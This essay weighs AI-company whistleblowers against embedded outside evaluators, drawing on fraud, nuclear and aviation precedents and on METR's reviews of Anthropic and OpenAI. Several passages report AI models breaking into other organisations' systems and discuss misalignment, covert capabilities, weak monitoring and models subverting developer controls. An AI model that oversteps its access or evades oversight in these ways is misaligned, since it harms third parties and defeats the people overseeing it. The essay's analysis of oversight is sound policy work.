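The three also feared that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to end METR's work or limit its access. That did not happen in the following weeks, and in November OpenAI announced access agreements with METR and three other evaluators. Even so, employees may answer an authorised evaluator's questions more cautiously after seeing a colleague lose his job because of, by his account, how he answered such questions.

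Koch argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. Sam Altman had called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea" on 12 September. But Koch and two co-authors wrote the commentary as advocates for AI whistleblowers, and it does not establish whether the researchers shared the kind of information OpenAI had agreed to share. If they did not, the firings would be consistent with the promise, because a company can welcome evaluators on agreed terms and still punish disclosures outside them.

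On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent Altman 11 sets of questions, including what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November, Constantin reported. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" but relied largely on press reports, so their letter is not independent evidence of retaliation. Individual members of Congress cannot force a company to answer.

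California's subpoena and a reported Federal Trade Commission investigation concerned AI safety and security more broadly, and nothing public connects either to the dismissals. No lawsuit or formal complaint by any of the three had become public by the end of October. The researchers may have been negotiating or taking advice, and any report they made to the Attorney General under SB 53 would be confidential.

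One of the House Democrats' questions was whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The answer could provide better evidence of a wider effect. The number of internal safety reports before and after October would be better evidence still, though a fall could mean either that staff were afraid to report problems or that they had fewer to report.

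## What whistleblowing has achieved in other industries

There are too few known cases at AI companies to show how often an employee's report leads to a stronger safeguard, but corporate fraud, nuclear power and aviation have much longer records. Employees expose a substantial minority of the large frauds that come to light, but most of those who give their names suffer for it, and few win the retaliation claims they bring. In safety regulation, the effect of a report depends largely on whether the official who receives it can check it and act on it.

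### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and removed those that were against smaller or foreign companies, were dismissed by judges, or settled for less than $3 million. They then read about 800 news articles on each remaining case to find out who first brought the problem to light.

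The companies' own managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds, usually after a change of leadership or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 26 of the other 152, or 17%, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 22, financial analysts 21, and journalists and industry regulators 20 each. Auditors, whose job is to check the accounts, exposed only 16, and the SEC exposed 10.

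In a study of 216 corporate frauds, employees exposed 12%. Their true share may be higher, because some journalists may have had a secret tip from inside the company. But the study includes only frauds that somebody caught. The same three economists later studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, because Andersen's collapse had brought those companies under fresh scrutiny. They estimated that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. If the 216 frauds were a third of the real total, employees exposed about 4% of all frauds. This figure is rough, and it leaves out frauds that companies stopped early because an employee complained internally.

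Tips seem to work better when the company is the victim. In a 2024 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, tips uncovered 43% of frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Most of those frauds were thefts from the employer, which managers have good reason to stop. But an employee who thinks a model's safeguards are too weak is usually challenging a decision that managers made.

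Part of the fraud evidence applies quite well to AI. Dyck and colleagues argue that employees are good at detecting fraud because they come across it in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to look for it. The hypothetical tester with the 12 dangerous answers also found the problem by doing the job.

Reporting fraud and reporting inadequate AI safeguards require an employee to prove different things. Fraud breaks a settled rule and leaves records, so an investigator can compare the accounts with the invoices. An employee who tests an AI model also has a record, but the dispute with managers is about a forecast of how many people will misuse the model and how much harm they could do. The closest AI equivalent of fraud is a false public claim about a test result, which an employee could expose with the claim and the test record.

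### What rewards change

Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. The government pays a large share of American healthcare bills, so Dyck and colleagues compared healthcare with other industries to test whether money encourages employees to speak up. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%) but only 19 of the 135 in other industries (14%). The gap remained after the researchers accounted for regulation and the number of management layers in each industry's companies. The healthcare sample is small, but a gap that wide would rarely arise by chance.

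The usual objection to rewards is that they attract baseless accusations. The researchers filtered out 13 of 30 healthcare lawsuits as weak, compared with 272 of 471 elsewhere, so weak cases were not more common in healthcare. But these were shareholder lawsuits, not employee tips, and a government office could still receive many poor tips that never led to a shareholder lawsuit.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 brought whistleblower rewards to securities law. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when the penalties in a case exceed $1 million, and by 2024 it had paid more than $2 billion.

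A similar reward scheme would do little under California's SB 53, because the maximum penalty for a company is $1 million. Even a 30% share of that would be $300,000, much less than a typical engineer at Anthropic reports earning in a year. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines but offers no rewards.

Rewards also depend on a proven violation, so a tester who reported a lawful danger would receive nothing, however serious it was. A reward that grows with the penalty gives an employee some reason to wait while a small violation becomes a large one. Waiting might be tolerable with false invoices, but it would be reckless with a model that helps people make biological weapons.

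### What happened after Sarbanes-Oxley

The employees who exposed these frauds often suffered badly for it. In 37% of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed unnamed. Of those who gave their names, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Many also said they had to move to another industry, and often to another town.

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress tried to improve the position of employee whistleblowers with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law required listed companies to set up confidential, anonymous channels for complaints about accounting, and it prohibited retaliation. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that this brought more employees forward. Employees exposed 18% of the externally detected frauds that ended before the law and 13% of those that ended after it. The 38 later cases are too few to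 show a real decline, but they don't support the hope that protection alone would produce many more disclosures.

The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period. New rules had given auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and independent directors, rather than managers, now hired them. Several other reforms took effect at about the same time, so the study cannot show which one mattered. Still, the pattern suggests that giving professional checkers a clear duty can achieve more than protecting employees who choose to speak up.

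Half of the 16 auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors at companies where any outsider exposed a fraud. An AI developer that chooses its own evaluators could likewise drop one that finds its safeguards inadequate. Evaluators also have no agreed standard for how often a biological weapons filter may fail, whereas auditors can apply accounting standards.

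### How employees fare in retaliation claims

In *Unfulfilled Expectations*, law professor Moberly examined how Sarbanes-Oxley's ban on retaliation worked in its first three years. An employee complains first to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the part of the Labor Department that investigates such claims. Either side can then ask for a new hearing before an administrative judge. Moberly obtained every decision at both stages, which avoids the bias of studying only published cases.

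Employees won 13 of the 361 cases that OSHA decided (3.6%) and 6 of the 93 that judges decided. Lawyers had expected employees to do well, because the law set the same favourable burden of proof that SB 53 and the proposed federal AI bill use.

Most of them lost before anyone considered whether the company had retaliated. Two-thirds of the claims that lost at OSHA, and 95% of those that lost before judges, failed on legal or procedural grounds. Some employees had missed the 90-day deadline, some worked for a private contractor or subsidiary of a listed company, and others had complained about fraud in general instead of fraud against shareholders. In the handful of cases where judges considered retaliation, employees won 56% of the time. OSHA found for employees in only 11% of the cases that got that far, and Moberly argues that it applied the burden of proof incorrectly.

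SB 53 leaves room to argue about which employees and dangers it covers. If courts read it as narrowly as the Labor Department read Sarbanes-Oxley, its favourable burden of proof would help few AI whistleblowers.

Congress has since doubled the Sarbanes-Oxley deadline to 180 days, but the success rate has not improved. The Center for Public Integrity (2010) reported that the Labor Department had upheld 25 claims and dismissed 1,066 by the end of June 2010. OSHA publishes more recent outcomes for each whistleblower law, and the table shows totals for fiscal years 2018 to 2023.

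| Law | Upheld | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn or taken to court | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 9 | 156 | 466 | 172 | 803 |
| Nuclear whistleblower law | 2 | 43 | 91 | 23 | 159 |
| Aviation whistleblower law | 13 | 81 | 330 | 60 | 484 |

Employees won about 2% of the Sarbanes-Oxley cases that OSHA ruled on. Settlements were much more common, at 19% of all outcomes. A settlement may be a fair payment to someone the company wronged, or a small sum to end a weak case. The figures do not distinguish between the two, and the amounts are usually secret.

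Some of the losing claims were surely weak, and companies' lawyers say most were, but poor investigation probably caused some employees to lose good cases. Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program* describes an official audit of investigations under Sarbanes-Oxley and two other laws in the year to October 2009. About 80% of them failed to meet at least one of eight essential requirements.

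The low success rates show that an employee should not rely on winning. The laws may still protect employees by deterring managers from firing them, but nobody can count how often that happens. An employee of an AI company suing under SB 53 would go straight to court, while the federal AI bill would send complaints to the Labor Department first. A different office might handle those complaints by then, because the department has proposed moving its whistleblower programmes out of OSHA, except the one for workplace safety, according to JD Supra.

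### Inspectors and allegations at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own staff, called resident inspectors, at each operating nuclear power plant, so it does not depend on employees to tell it what is happening there. Even reactors in the top performance category receive thousands of hours of inspection under its basic programme, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. A reactor in the lowest category has to shut down, NucNet notes. The commission can also impose fines, and in 2025 it took 71 escalated (more serious) enforcement actions against companies and individuals, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026).

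Alongside the inspections, the NRC runs a programme for allegations, which are unverified claims of wrongdoing or inadequate safety. Employees, contractors and members of the public can make them. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 counts 261 allegations. The commission substantiated 18% of the reactor allegations it closed that year. The rest were wrong or the NRC could not confirm them, and it took technical staff to find out which ones were valid.

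The Saint Lucie plant in Florida shows how the two programmes work together. Allegations from people working there rose from 4 in 2023 to 20 in 2024, well above the level at which the NRC looks more closely at a plant of that size. The NRC therefore sent a specialist team to interview about 75 people in the operations department. The team concluded that senior managers' behaviour had left most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command. In the same year, a separate team interviewed 12 people from other departments and found that they felt free to speak, so a general check of the plant could easily have missed the problem.

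At Quad Cities in Illinois, allegations also rose sharply, from 3 to 11. The NRC spoke to 179 people there and found that they were comfortable raising concerns. The rise in allegations meant something different at each plant, and the NRC could find out what only by visiting. California's Attorney General will face the same problem when interpreting the number of SB 53 reports.

Reports at Saint Lucie also had consequences. The NRC counted 35 allegations about the plant from January 2022 to June 2026. It substantiated 9 of them and took regulatory action, though several allegations can concern the same matter. Its inspectors also returned in December 2024 and March 2025 to check what had changed in the operations department, rather than simply accepting the company's assurances.

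Resident inspectors do not make whistleblowers unnecessary. In the 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, objected that the Millstone plant in Connecticut was moving all of a reactor's fuel into a storage pool at once, although the reactor's licence documents assumed a smaller load. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had known of the practice for years and tolerated it. In 1996 Galatis appeared on the cover of Time. The commission then kept all three Millstone reactors closed until it was satisfied they were safe to restart, and one never reopened. Dyck and colleagues, who include the case in their study, report that his coworkers shunned him and that he said he would not blow the whistle again.

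An AI regulator could copy much of this system, including the site visits, the confidential interviews and the threat of closure. The detailed requirements that inspectors apply would be harder to copy. Galatis could compare what the reactor did with what its licence documents assumed, and his complaint did not depend on predicting an accident. The tester has no such document unless the developer has written a precise limit into its safety framework. An inspector who reviewed the 12 dangerous answers would have to make a judgement that nuclear inspectors can often avoid.

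### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the design but had delegated much of the detailed work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf.

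People inside Boeing had seen signs of the danger. The House of Representatives' transport committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, which is what later happened. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the simulator result, but the committee found no evidence that the agency had heard of it.

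Delegation gave these employees the access and expertise to spot a problem, but Boeing still paid them and managed their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. The law gave them little reassurance, because the main aviation whistleblower statute covered airlines and their contractors, and Congress did not extend it to aircraft manufacturers until December 2020.

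A less specific warning came from Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory. In June 2018 he urged the head of the 737 programme to pause production because exhausted employees were making mistakes. Boeing kept the line running. Pierson was right to worry about quality, but investigators blamed the crashes mainly on the design of the software and on how little pilots knew about it, so a pause at the factory might not have prevented them.

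More disclosure would probably have helped before the first crash. It is less clear that it would have helped afterwards, when the FAA already knew a great deal and had both the expertise to understand the risk and the power to stop the flights. In December 2018 the agency estimated that the software could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a solution, and grounded it only after the second crash.

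The case closely parallels AI, where frontier developers also judge their own safeguards. Like the tester's 12 in 100, the test pilot's ten seconds was a measurement that the company had to interpret. Boeing's employees were in a stronger position in one respect, because aviation has long-established rules on how likely a catastrophic failure is allowed to be, while AI safeguards have no equivalent standard. If the test pilot's result had reached an independent engineer, that person could have asked whether the design still met those rules.

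The two industries also differ in how failures become visible. A plane crash leaves wreckage and flight recorders, and the second crash made the fault almost impossible to deny. If an AI model helped someone make a weapon, investigators might never learn of its role.

### How shared silence changes the odds

At Saint Lucie, reluctance to speak affected most of a department at once. This bears on the common assumption that if enough employees know about a problem, one of them will report it. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much that depends on whether they decide independently.

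Suppose 20 employees at a company know that a safeguard is inadequate, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Now suppose that at half of all companies the climate is so bad that nobody reports, while at the other half each employee has a 10% chance of reporting. The average employee's chance of reporting is still 5%, but the chance that a company has at least one report falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or 44%.

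A report also has to reach someone who understands it and can act on it. If recipients understand 50% of reports and can compel a change in 40% of those cases, one report in five succeeds. The table shows this calculation and how the result changes when one of the assumptions changes.

| Invented case | At least one person speaks | The safeguard improves |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people know, each 5% likely to speak | 64% | 13% |
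| Same average, but half of companies silent | 44% | 9% |
| 20 people know, each 10% likely to speak | 88% | 18% |
| 20 people know, each 5% likely, recipient twice as likely to be able to act | 64% | 26% |
| 3 people know, each 5% likely to speak | 14% | 3% |
| 3 people know, each 10% likely to speak | 27% | 5% |

When 20 people know, doubling their willingness to speak raises the chance of a better safeguard from 13% to 18%, while doubling the recipient's power to act raises it to 26%. Legal protection matters relatively more when only three people know, because if one stays silent, few others can speak up. The tester's team could easily be that small.

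The calculation doesn't account for several people making the same report being more convincing than one, or for managers who may behave better because they fear a disclosure. But it is realistic to assume shared silence at AI companies, because employees often have the same managers, own equity in the same business and sign the same contracts, as many did with OpenAI's old exit agreements.

An outside channel can reduce the problem if employees trust it more than they trust their managers. Operators at Saint Lucie would not take safety concerns up their chain of command, but people at the plant did report to the NRC. If staff were afraid to use any channel, a regulator that waited for reports could not distinguish their company from one with no problems. The NRC could tell the difference because its inspectors could enter the plant and ask staff.

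## What outside reviewers with inside access add

Outside reviewers can enter an AI developer only by invitation, unlike nuclear inspectors, who can enter a plant whether or not its owner agrees. Anthropic and OpenAI began inviting reviewers in 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. To catch the next such problem, reviewers have to see models, monitoring and company procedures before release.

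### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning its models acting against human intentions, was low. In February the company had called this risk very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The argument relies on claims that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities (roughly, the skill to do serious harm unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave.

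Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included material the public version left out, and call their review "relatively lightweight". They did not have the employee-like access that METR received for another project.

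The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic had assessed the level of risk correctly. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

That makes the agreement fragile. If the next model is much better at acting unnoticed, METR loses its main reason for agreeing, and the case has to depend on safeguards that did little to persuade METR this time.

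A reviewer could reach the same kind of split verdict on the hypothetical tester's 12 dangerous answers in 100 attempts. The reviewer might agree with the tester that the filter is weak, but agree with the managers that the risk is low because the model knows too little to help anyone build a weapon. The finding of low risk might no longer hold once the company trained a better model.

The withheld material included examples that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader who saw only the public version would probably have overestimated that safeguard.

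Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed no conclusions in response to the company's comments. That is to Anthropic's credit, but the right to veto still makes published reviews harder to interpret, because outsiders don't know how many others a company has blocked.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's February report, this time on the risk of AI automating research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied partly on evidence that had emerged after the report's main model came out. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. METR also noticed that Anthropic's summary of a survey on how people used the model had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and it expected the company to revise the public version. Reviewers routinely check for errors like this,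 which few employees would report to the Attorney General.

### What closer access added

METR's other project put the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data and took no payment. Their time comes to roughly 1,100 hours (2.5 people × 11 weeks × 40 hours), while US nuclear inspectors spend thousands of hours on even a well-run reactor.

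The team studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August Anthropic had publicly called the speed-up significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and a higher true figure was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

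METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement described a figure of 1.97 as less than 2, which is true, so an employee would have struggled to show that it broke a law. METR pointed out that "about two" would have told readers more, and it did not have to show a violation to do so.

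According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public could not see it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the existence of the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

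The November assessment drew on weeks inside the company but was published without most of its best evidence. Readers therefore had to take more of it on trust than they did with the October review, which drew on one document and was published without redactions. Reviews of other subjects may lose less, because the November assessment covered research speed, which is commercially sensitive.

METR's requests for data also helped uncover an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as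 serious. It might have missed the fourth case for longer if no outsider had asked for the records.

### Who sets the terms

Anthropic announced its current arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic likens them to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

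Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings but can still require redactions in narrow categories. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists examples including customer data, communications with lawyers and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. But Anthropic decides what falls into each category, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026), so METR cannot overrule a redaction.

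OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. Goodfire will analyse models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

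Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the conditions outside reviewers work under. Transluce has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception, and takes no payment. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

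Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious limit, because experimental models under internal testing carried out the Hugging Face attack. But the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee directly. OpenAI's employees have no such route, according to AIWI's assessment of OpenAI's reporting policy.

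Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would give outside evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that promise. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling a different promise, made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which both companies joined in September. According to Anthropic, signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers it plausible that OpenAI has met the accord while falling short of Altman's pledge. If so, the accord requires little, since both a six-week pilot and Anthropic's much deeper arrangement would satisfy it.

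All these arrangements depend on the developer's agreement, and none allows a reviewer to stop a release. A developer could also decline to renew an arrangement after an unwelcome finding. The EU's AI Office has legal powers to examine a model and require changes, but it is not obliged to use them before each release.

### The case for relying on employees

Employees can notice problems that a visitor might never think to look for. The Next Web describes one that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on about 133 million chats between contractors and its models. An outsider who tested only the public product would have found its filters working. The people who set up or used the contractors' system had a better chance of spotting the problem. However, SB 53 would not have protected a contractor who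 reported the danger.

Unlike an outside reviewer, an employee also doesn't need the company's invitation. Transluce cannot publish its results on an internal-only model, but a covered employee who reasonably fears a catastrophe can report concerns about that model to California's Attorney General. Even if Anthropic redacts a confidential figure from METR's public report, federal trade secret law protects an employee who gives that figure to an official in confidence to report a suspected violation of law.

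Reports cost the state little, since it pays only for people to read them and follow up, but a good review occupies scarce specialists for weeks. If the tester has already recorded 12 failures in 100 attempts, asking the company for that record is quicker than sending a new team to rediscover the problem.

Employees are especially useful when a company lies. A reviewer who receives only selected tests might believe that the safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests. The tester knows about the 88% result and can tell the authorities about it. METR's embedded team might eventually find it too, but only if it knew where to look.

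These advantages depend on someone speaking up, and silence can be very weak evidence that safeguards are adequate. Suppose half of all safeguards are inadequate, 20 people know when one is, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. Suppose also that nobody reports an adequate safeguard. If no report arrives, the chance that the safeguard is inadequate falls from 50% to 26%. If only three people know, it falls only to 46%. If everyone at the company is too frightened to report, it stays at 50%.

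### The case for outside review

A review can happen on schedule even if nobody is worried or brave enough to complain. Anthropic's commitment to regular risk reports gave METR something to examine in both the spring and the autumn. The fourth hacking incident surfaced during this kind of routine work, after a search for such incidents had missed it.

Scheduled reviews can come late. METR published its misalignment review on 20 October, more than three months after the 15 July cut-off for the models it covered. An employee could have objected the same day a test went wrong. Embedded reviewers should be quicker, but they still have to finish their analysis and go through the company's redaction process.

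Review also lets the company and the reviewer agree in advance on what the company has to show. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research will assess whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Managers cannot answer an unfavorable finding on one of these questions simply by saying that they had already considered the matter. But neither these questions nor METR's test of whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion includes a pass mark. If a reviewer examined the tester's filter, someone would still have to decide whether a 12% failure rate is too high.

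Unlike an employee's complaint, a review can conclude that a safeguard is good enough. Suppose, in the same invented example, that a reviewer catches 80% of inadequate safeguards and wrongly fails 10% of adequate ones. If a safeguard passes this review, the chance that it is inadequate drops from 50% to 18%. If the reviewer caught only 30% of inadequate safeguards, approval would leave the chance at 44%, hardly better than silence from a team of three. But the approval would sound much more reassuring than silence and might discourage anyone from looking further.

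The quality of the reviewers is therefore crucial, and so far the companies choose them. In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges pointed out that a financial auditor with such close ties might have to step aside.

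METR's later work counters part of this criticism. A captured reviewer probably wouldn't have called its host's report far from adequate, or suggested that the company had plausibly crossed a threshold. The ties could still affect which questions METR pursues and how hard it pushes, and readers would have difficulty detecting this. The point about revocable authority also stands however good METR's work is, because only a law or a binding contract could change that.

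METR has tried to depend less on any single company by reviewing several together. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR sent each company a private report and wrote the public version, and the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. One company's refusal is more conspicuous in a shared exercise, but each could still refuse.

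### What each needs from the other

Even a reviewer with a company laptop depends on people who know where the important records are. METR's fifteen or so interviews at Anthropic could cover only a small part of what staff knew. Сизов quotes Anthropic as encouraging employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. That is the right instruction, but no known US law protects an employee whom the company later accuses of sharing too much. OpenAI has already dismissed its technical contact for METR in a dispute over what he shared.

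OpenAI's rules also make staff testimony harder to use. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule prevents an assessor from publishing rumors as fact, but it also gives OpenAI influence over what the public learns from its staff.

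A candid employee can help a reviewer avoid this problem. The reviewer would need OpenAI's confirmation to publish a tester's remark that the filters were weak. But if the tester also named the test and the week it took place, the reviewer could ask for the record and count the 12 answers. The reviewer could then base the finding on the record, without mentioning the tester in the report. A company could still redact the finding as confidential, though OpenAI has agreed not to ask Apollo for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable.

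Reports to officials need reviewers just as much. California's Attorney General may lack staff who can judge the tester's evidence, and the law would not protect an employee who took it to METR instead. The state could receive the report and hire an evaluator, bound to secrecy, to assess it. Testing the model would still require the company's cooperation or a court's help.

SB 53 doesn't protect evaluators' staff, and the developer can end their access. If one of the six METR employees at Anthropic wanted to tell the Attorney General that managers had hidden the 12 answers from the public, METR might have to choose between supporting that report and keeping the access that all its future reviews at the company depend on.

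Public money and a legal right of entry would make that choice easier. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence.
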